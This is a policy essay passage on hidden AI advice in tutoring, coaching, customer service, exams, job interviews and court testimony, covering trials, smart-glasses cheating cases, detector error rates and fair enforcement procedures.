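The evidence on tutoring is better. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large randomised trial of live AI advice to tutors. In the trial, 783 tutors taught maths by text chat to 1,013 pupils, most of them from low-income families in the southern United States. When a pupil made a mistake, a tutor with access to the system could press a button to see three suggested replies. The tutor could edit them, ask for new ones, choose a different teaching strategy or ignore them.

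Pupils had to pass a short test on each topic before moving on. They passed in 62% of sessions with tutors who did not have the system and 66% with tutors who did.

| Tutors | Pass rate without access | Pass rate with access |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% |

The gains were smaller for better tutors, as they were for better customer service agents. They most likely came from changes in how tutors taught. Tutors with access to the AI asked pupils to explain their reasoning about 10% more often and gave less empty praise than those without it. Pupils in both groups rated their tutors about the same, including on whether the tutor cared how well they did.

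The trial found no significant improvement in end-of-year maths scores, but it was poorly suited to detecting one because it lasted about seven weeks and pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the system. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, so a school should treat the result as promising and measure its own pupils over at least a year.

The paper's main text doesn't say what the pupils or their parents knew about the system. It does describe some protection for their data: the software removed names and sent only part of each chat to outside language models. Tutors preferred the suggestions when the models received more of the chat, so a school has to decide how much of a child's conversation to share for better suggestions.

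Pupils trust a tutor to notice what they have misunderstood. An AI adviser can help with this by suggesting questions, but if it keeps supplying finished explanations, the tutor could stop thinking about the pupil. A school should tell parents and pupils in plain words that software suggests questions to the tutor, let any pupil have lessons without it, and test pupils without help from the tutor or the adviser. Tutors also need permission and time to reword suggestions, because some have found them too advanced for the pupil's age.

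Coaching has no comparable trial, and its professional codes are general. The current Code of Ethics of the International Coaching Federation, the largest coaching body, took effect in April 2025. It requires coaches to protect confidentiality, describe their services honestly and agree terms with the client, and these duties apply when a coach uses an AI tool in a session. But the code doesn't appear to set a rule for AI suggestions that a coach receives while the client is talking. A coach could keep a client's data safe, mention "AI tools" in her contract, and still let the client assume that the coach came up with every question herself.

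Coaching bodies could close this gap with a one-sentence rule requiring coaches to say, before the first session, whether software will suggest questions or responses while they talk. Until then, a coach can disclose this in her own agreement with clients and promise not to use the software when giving her personal opinions.

### Refusing the tool and departing from its hints

Workers could reject the advice in every trial of customer service, clinics and tutoring described above. Agents at the software company often ignored suggestions. They followed 38% on average, and half of the monthly averages lay between 23% and 50%.

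Bonuses can pressure agents to use an assistant even when it is optional. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of an agent's take-home pay and depended on targets such as chats per hour. They also said that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them. Suppose an employer set its target at 1.97 problems an hour, the average before it introduced the assistant, and later raised it by the average gain to 2.27. An agent who had just met the old target would lose her bonus if she kept working at the same speed without the assistant. The employer should set separate targets for people who work without it, or keep the old ones.

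Penda put pressure on its staff more directly. At first, officers who could see the red warnings left almost as many unresolved as officers who could not. Penda then tracked how often each officer finished a visit with a red warning unresolved, told them how they ranked against their colleagues, and coached them. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell from 35–40% to about 20%. Treatment errors fell by 12.7% in this period, compared with 4.3% during the introduction, although Penda had meanwhile made the tool faster and more reliable.

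The ranking may have helped patients, but it treated every unresolved warning as a bad sign, so an officer could improve her rank by giving in to a warning that was wrong. The physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46% of the visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis. In visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, they found a treatment error they considered important 68% of the time. These figures are rough because they include officers who never saw the warnings, and because the physicians often disagreed with each other.

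One officer described a tool that kept flagging injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. The officer had a good reason to prescribe the injection, and an employer who counted that decision as a failure would be teaching staff to give worse care.

Employers should review the cases where workers reject the AI's hints instead of just counting them. Each month, a colleague could read a random sample of rejected hints and decide whether the worker was right, wrong or somewhere in between. The operator would correct the AI when the worker was right, and a worker who was wrong would get advice instead of a lower ranking. The reviewer should also read some hints that workers followed, so that those who reject hints aren't the only ones under scrutiny.

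Requiring someone to read a hint is different from requiring her to follow it. A clinic may reasonably insist that officers read serious warnings, because missing one could cause a patient's death. In the 2025 study, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool produced several warnings, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. A shop has no such reason to make its best agent read suggested greetings, and she should be free to turn them off. A therapist or coach should always be able to refuse an adviser, since the client is paying for the therapist's or coach's own attention.

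The software company's assistant was trained on the best workers' chats. Over time they too followed its advice more often, although the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if these workers stop inventing better answers, later versions will have less to learn from, and suggest paying people for the examples they contribute. An employer that relies on its experts in this way at least shouldn't penalise them for departing from advice built on their own work.

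### The conditions compared

| Setting | Who benefits | What the counterpart trusts the human to supply | Can the counterpart refuse? | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Customers, newer agents and the company | Correct facts, a fair hearing and honest opinions | Yes, if the agent can switch the tool off | Notice at the start, optional hints, checks on repeat contacts |
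| Meetings | Quieter members, if the prompts work | Their own views | Hard for one person in a group | Agreement from everyone, the same tool for all, no individual figures for managers |
| Clinics | Patients whose errors it catches, and less experienced staff | Examination and final judgement | Yes, after an explanation of what they lose | Notice, tested warnings, review of departures |
| Therapy and peer support | Helpers who struggle for words, and perhaps clients | Attention and sincere understanding | Hard for someone in distress | No suggested wording in therapy; in peer support, an open choice and a human alternative |
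| Tutoring | Pupils of weaker tutors | Attention to what the pupil misunderstands | Only if the school offers equal lessons without it | Notice to parents and pupils, questions before answers, tests without help |
| Coaching | Possibly both, but no trial shows it | Attention, experience and personal opinion | Yes, if agreed before the first session | Specific notice, no hints for personal opinions, a session without the tool on request |

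Notice and consent are weakest as safeguards when the other person in the conversation can't easily refuse. A distressed person won't study a notice, and a pupil won't usually argue with a teacher. In those settings, the operator should limit what the AI adviser may suggest instead of relying on consent.

### How an acceptable tool becomes unacceptable

Suppose a phone company tells callers at the start of each call that an AI is advising its agents, and lets agents reject any suggestion. A widow calls to cancel her late husband's contract, and the AI suggests offering her a cheaper plan. The agent ignores the suggestion, cancels the contract and tells her how to keep the voicemail greeting he recorded. The suggestion did no harm, and on another call it might have saved someone money.

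Now the company requires agents to read out every suggestion. The agent has to offer the widow a cheaper plan, then a free month, then a family discount. The agent knows why none of these makes sense, but is no longer allowed to skip them. The company can't defend the change with the results from the software company or Alibaba, because agents in those studies were free to ignore the assistant. At the software company, they ignored most of its suggestions.

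Compulsory scripts would do similar damage elsewhere. Tutors would have to send explanations they could see were too difficult for the child, and the clinical officer would have to prescribe tablets to a patient who was vomiting. An employer may still require exact words when the law does, such as a statement of cancellation rights. A lawyer can check that kind of fixed statement in advance, unlike a sentence the adviser wrote two seconds ago.

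Hiding the adviser causes a different problem, even if its suggestions stay optional. Suppose the company lets agents ignore the suggestions again but removes the notice to customers, because fewer customers accept offers when they know that software suggested them. That drop in sales is evidence that the notice was material to customers' decisions. Without the notice, a customer has no reason to ask for a call without the adviser, even when the agent reads out a suggested opinion as her own.

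If the agent can't depart from the script and the customer doesn't know there is one, she hears a person but nobody on the call is using judgement on her behalf. An operator can guard against gradually reaching this point by making approval depend on how the tool is used as well as on the tool itself. If the operator changes the notice, the targets or the agents' freedom to reject hints, the approval should lapse until someone outside the sales department has reviewed the tool again.

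## Keeping hidden advice out of exams, job interviews and testimony

Exams, job interviews and testimony are meant to show what one person knows, can do or remembers. Hiding an adviser in these settings fails both parts of the test for acceptable concealment, and disclosing the adviser still doesn't give the examiner, employer or judge the information they wanted. The organiser therefore has to prohibit the help itself, enforce that rule without punishing honest people, and change the format where enforcement doesn't work.

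### The Hong Kong test

In 2025 Meng Zili, who researches AI glasses at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, noticed a student's stylish glasses while supervising an exam. They were ordinary, but they gave him the idea of trying a commercial AI pair on an undergraduate engineering exam, Liu reports in *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams*. The AI glasses sent the questions to a language model and displayed its answers on the lenses. The answers scored 92.5%, according to Times Higher Education's *'Checkmate' looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026). That was among the top five results in a class of more than 100, whose average was 72.

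The result comes from one exam in one subject. It shows that the device could read the questions and produce good answers, but not that a nervous candidate could copy them down without an invigilator noticing. Hardware may also limit cheating. One student in Jacobs's *Students in China are renting smart glasses to cheat on exams* rarely wore his glasses because they heated up and ran out of power after a few hours. Answer quality is unlikely to be much of a limit, because stronger models have appeared since the test, which Jacobs reports used ChatGPT 5.2.

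### Cases and new rules in 2026

South Korea's first two reported cases came in May 2026, when two people wore AI glasses while taking an English test that many employers use in hiring. The organisers cancelled their results and banned them for four years, according to Gamereactor's *Smartglasses are the new trendy way to cheat in school exams*. In October, invigilators caught students wearing smart glasses in admission exams at two universities in Seoul. One of the universities, the University of Seoul, barred its applicant from its exams for three years (Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI glasses could cost students two CSATs* describes both cases). In Taiwan, Liu reports, invigilators at a medical school's entrance exam saw an applicant staring oddly at the paper, inspected the applicant's glasses and found the frame was giving off heat.

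The top scorer in the first round of South Korea's 2026 tax accountant exam missed only one of 160 questions, and the resulting suspicion led the government to promise "zero tolerance" of AI glasses, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't vows zero tolerance against cheating with AI glasses* (2026). In mid-November he admitted that he had used a miniature camera, an AI tool and a smartphone, all of which an inspection limited to glasses would have missed.

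His confession came days before the 19 November College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), the national university entrance exam. The education minister told parliament that staff would inspect every candidate's glasses in every session, as The Straits Times reports in *South Korea to inspect glasses worn by exam candidates*. The ministry assigned a trained official to each of the 1,312 exam centres and set up a hotline for doubtful cases. It did not use radio-signal detectors but may in 2027.

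The CSAT rules set separate penalties for wearing a device, having one and refusing an inspection:

| What the candidate did | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Wore a smart device during the exam | Result cancelled, and no CSAT the following year |
| Brought one into the room but did not wear it | Result cancelled |
| Refused an inspection | After a separate review, possibly the same penalty as for wearing one |

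These distinctions are useful because a forgotten smartwatch in a bag is weaker evidence of cheating than smart glasses a candidate is wearing. The minister now wants to lengthen the one-year ban to between three and ten years, which would make a wrong decision much more harmful to an honest student.

Other countries have concentrated on warnings and device bans. In June 2026, China required screening of all glasses at its university entrance exam, which more than ten million people take each year. That month, the head of England's exam regulator warned that AI glasses and earpieces could make cheating worse. In the worst cases, students who cheat could lose all their A-level grades (Davies, 2026, *More students could resort to using smart tech to cheat*). In the United States, the College Board banned smart glasses from the SAT, its university admissions test, starting in March 2026, according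 to Gamereactor.

### Whether exams can still be protected

Thomas Corbin, who studies assessment at Deakin University in Australia, thinks exams can no longer be reliably protected. He calls wearable AI "as much of a challenge to exams as ChatGPT was to essays". He argues that most known cases were discovered by chance, when someone noticed a device or reported a classmate. Banning glasses would still leave earbuds and other devices. He also expects the burden of securing exam rooms, including the social harm of policing what people wear, to outweigh the value of the exam.

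Some evidence supports him. *AI smart glasses test Korea's ability to prevent CSAT cheating* (Jung, 2026) reports a survey in which 82.3% of teachers said that users of smart glasses would be hard to identify. Visual cues also go out of date quickly. In September 2025, the medical college at Chung-Ang University in Seoul told invigilators to watch for unusually thick frames. By July 2026, Samsung had unveiled AI glasses with slim frames (The Korea Times, 2026).

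The University of Auckland, which disciplined a student for taking AI glasses into a test, says its invigilators know what to look for. Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist there, believes the university is keeping up with cheats and will fall behind only when the technology fits into contact lenses. HKUST also thinks staff can still detect AI glasses. In summer 2026 it compared two models and tried six detection methods on one of them. It recommends device bans, patrols and physical inspection of frames as the most reliable defence. Its *Wearable AI Devices in Examinations* (2026) gives staff a checklist and a procedure for suspected glasses. Only people with an HKUST login can read the full report, so outsiders can't compare how many devices each method missed.

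Corbin is right that the cases invigilators catch reveal little about the ones they miss. But nobody appears to have counted the missed ones, so his claim that there are many is an inference. A mock exam would provide better evidence. The organisers would give some volunteers AI glasses and others ordinary ones, then count the devices that invigilators missed and the honest volunteers they accused.

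Whether his argument about cost holds depends on the exam. A country can inspect everyone's glasses once a year for a test that shapes people's careers. Lecturers have less help, although Herald Business' *Concerns grow over wearable devices beyond generative AI* describes a teaching assistant in Seoul who checked a class's glasses one by one during an April midterm. A routine quiz worth 5% of a grade probably doesn't justify such checks, and the lecturer could make it a practice exercise that doesn't count toward the grade.

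### Changing the exam

Two proposals from November 2026 would change the exam paper instead of searching harder for devices. In *PEACE-TEST-PROTOCOL* (2026), the exam authority prints a paper that candidates can read only through glasses it issues and collects. Everyone wears the same glasses, with prescription inserts if needed, so nobody has a reason to bring their own. *SEOYUN* (2026) would alter the document or the conditions for photographing it so that AI systems give less useful help. Neither is ready for a real exam. *SEOYUN* postpones testing whether people can read the altered papers, and an authority would need that evidence before asking anyone with poor eyesight to take such an exam.

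Oral exams are a more familiar option, and CQU's *Smart glasses make students better cheats* quotes the education professor Ken Purnell recommending them because AI makes tests of recall unreliable. Examiners can ask why a student chose one method over another, but the student could still get live advice from an in-ear adviser such as LlamaPIE, which is built for spoken conversation. Oral exams therefore need the same device rules as written ones, and examiners should ask about work they have watched the student do.

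Looi (2025) proposes that exams test what students can do with AI, including their judgement about when to rely on it. This suits skills that people will always use with software available, as long as every candidate gets the same tool. It would be a poor way to test whether a nurse can spot a dangerous dose when the system is down. A course that needs both abilities could have a short supervised exam without AI and a longer project with it. It should require a pass in each, so that a good project can't make up for failing the exam.

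### How a detector accuses honest people

Suppose 1,000 people take an exam and 5% of them cheat. A detector catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest candidates. The detector could be software that scores behaviour or an invigilator who watches for odd staring.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest candidates | About 48 | About 902 | 950 |
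| Total | About 88 | About 912 | 1,000 |

If 5% of candidates cheat, more than half of the people the detector flags are honest. A flag raises the chance that someone cheated from 5% to about 46%, which justifies investigating but falls far short of justifying a cancelled result. If only 1% cheat, the same detector flags 8 cheats and about 50 honest people, so about 86% of its flags are wrong.

The general formula is:

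Share of flagged people who cheated = *p* × *s* ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of candidates who cheat, *s* is the share of cheats the detector catches, and *f* is the share of honest candidates it flags. For 95% of flagged candidates to be cheats in this example, the detector could flag only about 1 honest candidate in 450. A seller's claim of "95% accuracy" does not show that its product can do this. The buyer needs separate figures for *s* and *f* from a test on candidates like its own.

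A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the 88 flagged people go through a second check that also catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. It would flag 32 cheats and two or three honest candidates, but 18 of the 50 cheats would escape, up from 10 after the first check. If both checks react to thick frames, the second will mostly repeat the first one's errors. Opening up a suspicious pair of glasses is a better second check than asking another person whether the student looked nervous.

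An unusually high score is no better proof of cheating. The suspicion about the tax accountant turned out to be right, but someone gets the top score in every exam, even when nobody cheats. In the Hong Kong class, up to four students may have scored higher than the AI glasses.

### A rule and a fair way to enforce it

A rule that lists devices will always miss some, while a rule that only says "no AI" doesn't cover a friend on the telephone. An exam authority could combine a ban on outside help with a short list of permitted items:

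> "During this exam you may use only the items on the list. You may not receive words, images, sounds or signals from any other person, device or software. If you need glasses, a hearing aid or another aid that has a camera, a microphone, a display or a wireless connection, tell us at least six weeks before the exam. We will agree on an aid you can use."

The notice period protects people whose only prescription glasses are smart glasses. Many consumer models accept prescription lenses, so someone may have bought a pair to see with and rarely use the AI. If she learns about the rule only when she arrives, she must either break it or take the exam without being able to read the paper. Notice gives her time to find an ordinary pair, and the authority should help if she can't afford one.

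Even students with ordinary glasses may worry about inspections. *Students take Korea's biggest college exam amid AI cheating fears* (Park, 2026) describes a CSAT candidate, Shin Ha-seong, who was anxious about his horn-rimmed frames. Officials had said that inspections should not unfairly target ordinary prescription glasses, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea races to curb AI cheating ahead of college entrance exam*. Inspecting everyone's glasses before the exam is fairer than picking out people with thick ones, and nobody then has to interpret a nervous student's behaviour. Exam authorities could also offer to check and tag unusual frames the day before.

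Disability aids are harder to regulate because they can contain the same parts as a cheating device. HKMU, a university in Hong Kong, has worked on glasses that caption speech for people with hearing loss. They pick up sound, send it to a server and display the text. A student may need captions for spoken instructions, but the authority can't easily tell whether the glasses are displaying captions or answers. The authority could lend her a device that only produces captions, provide a person to type the instructions, or give her the instructions in writing. It should settle this before the exam and tell the invigilators only which aid she may use, without naming her condition.

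If an invigilator becomes suspicious during the exam, these steps limit the damage to an honest candidate:

1. The invigilator records what she saw and when, and calls a trained colleague.
2. If they have to inspect the glasses at once, they do it quickly and in private, and give the candidate back the lost time. Otherwise they let her finish and inspect them afterwards.
3. The authority marks the paper as usual but withholds the result while it investigates.
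4. The candidate sees the evidence, including the known error rate of any detector, and can answer it with someone to help her.
5. A person who did not make the accusation decides whether she broke the rule. The decision can't rest on a detector's score, a pause, a glance or a high mark alone.
6. She can appeal to someone outside the exam centre before a long ban begins.

Jung reports that CSAT supervisors were to wait until a session ended before checking suspicions that arose during it. The exam body's guidelines also let them ask a student to take off her glasses and put them on the desk. Someone with poor sight can't read a question while an official examines her glasses, so step 2 should include a spare pair or extra time.

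If the evidence remains unclear, the authority can offer a new exam under closer supervision. Retaking the exam still takes time and causes worry for an honest candidate, who may also do worse on another day. The authority should therefore not treat a lower second score as proof that a candidate cheated the first time.

Invigilators also need rules and resources that make their job feasible. A Korean teachers' union asked for more time, extra staff, clear inspection procedures and clear rules on who is responsible for disputed cases, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. A teacher who can be blamed both for missing a device and for accusing the wrong student has good reason to avoid making any decision.

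### What the figures on job interviews measure

Nobody seems to have a sound estimate of how many job candidates use hidden live advice. The available figures come mostly from companies that sell something to employers or candidates, and some figures measure other things. Gartner, a research firm that advises employers, reported in 2025 that 6% of 3,000 candidates admitted to interview fraud. But it counted only candidates who had posed as someone else or had someone else pose as them. Its definition excludes a candidate who appears under his own name and reads from a hidden overlay such as Cluely's.

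Companies that sell detection software benefit from reporting high rates of cheating, and the share of interviews their software flags is not the same as the share of candidates who cheat. The detector in the exam example flagged 8.8% of candidates when 5% had cheated, and it would flag 5% if nobody had cheated. An employer should ignore such figures unless the seller confirmed the flagged cases in some other way.

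In 2024, Interviewing.io published a small experiment in which candidates secretly used ChatGPT in mock programming interviews. The company sells practice interviews with experienced engineers, so it has a stake in the results. Candidates passed 73% of interviews that used well-known questions word for word, 67% of those with modified versions, and 25% of those with questions the interviewers had written themselves. Each group had only about ten interviews. No interviewer reported suspecting cheating.

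The independent evidence mostly concerns whether people notice hidden advice. In the cyranoid and echoborg experiments, listeners who had no warning rarely realised that the speaker's words came from another source. Together with the mock interviews, this suggests that interviewers can't rely on their confidence that they would notice. These studies don't measure how many candidates cheat. The low pass rate on new questions is probably out of date, because models have become much better at unfamiliar programming problems since 2024.

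### Bans, in-person rounds and interviews with AI

Employers have tried three main responses:

| Response | What the employer learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI in remote interviews | What candidates can do alone, if they comply | Honest candidates compete with those who ignore the ban |
| In-person round | What the candidate can do alone, and who the candidate is | Travel is costly, and hard for some carers and disabled people |
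| Interview with AI allowed | How well the candidate works with the tool | Little about what the candidate can do without it |

A ban is easy to impose and at least lets honest people know what the employer expects. Anthropic's 2025 guidance for its job applicants lets them use AI to improve an application they have drafted and to prepare for interviews, but not during a live interview unless the company says so. The distinction is sensible because a candidate who prepares with AI still has to answer the interviewer's questions alone.

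Interviewing in person makes a ban easier to enforce. In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would hold at least one in-person round to make sure candidates had mastered the fundamentals. An employer can reduce the burden on candidates by inviting only finalists, paying for their travel, and offering a supervised room near their home. It should still ask everyone to put away phones and smart glasses, since an earpiece works just as well in person.

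Canva, a design software company, said in 2025 that it expected candidates for many engineering jobs to use AI tools in technical interviews. It replaced short textbook problems with larger, less clearly defined ones, so interviewers can watch what candidates ask the tool for and whether they catch its mistakes. Employers that allow AI should supply the tool, or candidates with expensive subscriptions will have an advantage. The interview also needs a short part without AI if the job includes client meetings or emergencies that the employee must handle unaided.

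For most skilled office jobs, the best arrangement is probably a task with AI allowed and one supervised conversation without it. The invitation should say whether AI is allowed in each part. An employer that uses an AI adviser to suggest questions or rate answers should disclose that too, because candidates will find it hard to respect a ban that applies only to them.

Suspected cheating needs as much care in a video interview as in an exam. A candidate who looks away and pauses may be reading hints, but she may also have a stammer, be translating in her head or be looking at notes she was told to bring. An employer that rejects people for these signs could discriminate unlawfully against disabled or foreign applicants. A better response is to tell the candidate about the interviewer's doubts and offer her a supervised second interview.

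### North Korean remote workers

Some people use hidden AI help to keep a job as well as to get one. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report describes North Korean operatives who used its Claude models to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical assessments and do daily work at large American technology companies. According to Anthropic, the models made this possible for people who otherwise couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English. The company had direct evidence from its users' activity, but outsiders can't examine the conversations behind its conclusions.

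US officials describe a larger scheme in which AI is only one of the tools. In June 2025 the Department of Justice said that North Korean workers had used stolen or false identities to get jobs at more than 100 American companies, with help from people in the United States and elsewhere. In July a court sentenced an Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, to eight and a half years in prison for her part in a scheme involving 309 American businesses. The FBI had warned in January that such workers used AI and face-swapping software in video interviews, and that some had stolen their employers' data and demanded money for it.

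These frauds weaken a common reason for not worrying about interviews, which is that a weak employee will soon be found out. If the adviser can do enough of the work, an employer may see acceptable results for months from someone who isn't the person it hired. A rule about AI in interviews does little to prevent this. The employer needs to verify identity during the interview, when the person starts and again later, as the FBI recommends. It should check every remote employee, because checking only people with Korean names or foreign accents would be discriminatory and would miss anyone using an American's stolen identity.

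### The witness with smart glasses

The clearest courtroom case comes from a dispute over who owned a London property company. Judge Agnello's judgment in *UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors* (2026) describes how Laimonas Jakstys, one of the claimants, gave evidence in the High Court through a Lithuanian interpreter on 19 January 2026.

From the start of cross-examination, the witness paused before replying, even after the interpreter had translated the question. After several questions, the opposing barrister, Sarah Walker, told the judge she could hear interference from around him. The interpreter, who was sitting beside him, could hear it too. Walker asked whether he could take off his glasses, because she knew smart glasses existed. They were smart glasses, and the judge told him to remove them.

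A few questions later, Mr Jakstys's phone began to broadcast a voice from inside his jacket. "There was clearly someone on the mobile phone talking to Mr Jakstys," the judge wrote. She had the phone and glasses handed to his solicitor. At the end of the day, the barristers inspected the glasses and switched them on, and the glasses connected to his phone.

Jakstys denied using the glasses to receive answers and said he thought ChatGPT had caused the voice. The judge found that this explanation "lacks any credibility". Jakstys's call log showed several calls that day with a contact saved as "abra kadabra", including one he made at 13:27, three minutes before he was due to start giving evidence. He said the contact was a taxi driver he had called to say he didn't know when he would finish. The judge found that the last call had connected to Jakstys's glasses and continued while he testified.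 Two days after the barristers inspected the glasses, Jakstys reported being robbed of his two phones, but he gave the court no police report.

The judge heard a person's voice, and ChatGPT came up only as the witness's excuse, so this was not a proven case of AI advice. Walker argued that a lawyer watching by video link had been coaching the witness. The judge said she did not have to determine who the coach was, only that someone had assisted or coached him in his replies.

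The judge rejected the witness's evidence "in its entirety". The glasses were an important reason, but she also found that other people had prepared his written statements, that he had disregarded his duty to disclose documents, and that he had claimed he could not read English, although he had signed several documents in it. The defendant Liudas Prusinskis won the case, and the court recognised him as the company's owner, according to Solicitors Journal's *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta Limited*.

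Jakstys's pauses alone would have been poor evidence, because a witness may pause while waiting for help, after losing it, or while trying to remember. His pauses began while he was wearing the glasses, but he also hesitated frequently after taking them off, when the judge thought he didn't know what to say. She had much more evidence, including a noise that two people heard, a voice from the phone, a connection that the barristers checked and a call log. Jakstys also had a chance to explain each of these before she reached her decision.

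Courts don't need a special AI offence for hidden advice, because the existing prohibition on coaching witnesses applies whether the words come from a lawyer, a friend or a program. HSF Kramer's *witness coaching when tech meets testimony* (2026) treats the case as a reminder of that prohibition. Courts do need a routine for checking devices. Before each witness takes the oath, an official could collect any phone or smart glasses and ask about hearing aids with a wireless connection. The court can provide captions or a hearing system through its own equipment. When the facts are in dispute, a witness who testifies by video should do so from a supervised room, because the judge can't inspect devices outside her view.

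People who represent themselves in court are in a different position when arguing their case than when testifying. English courts generally let a person without a lawyer bring a companion who takes notes and quietly gives advice. A judge could openly allow software to do some of the same work, though DoNotPay never asked a court for such permission before abandoning its earpiece plan. The permission would have to end when the person enters the witness box, because the court then needs to know what they remember.
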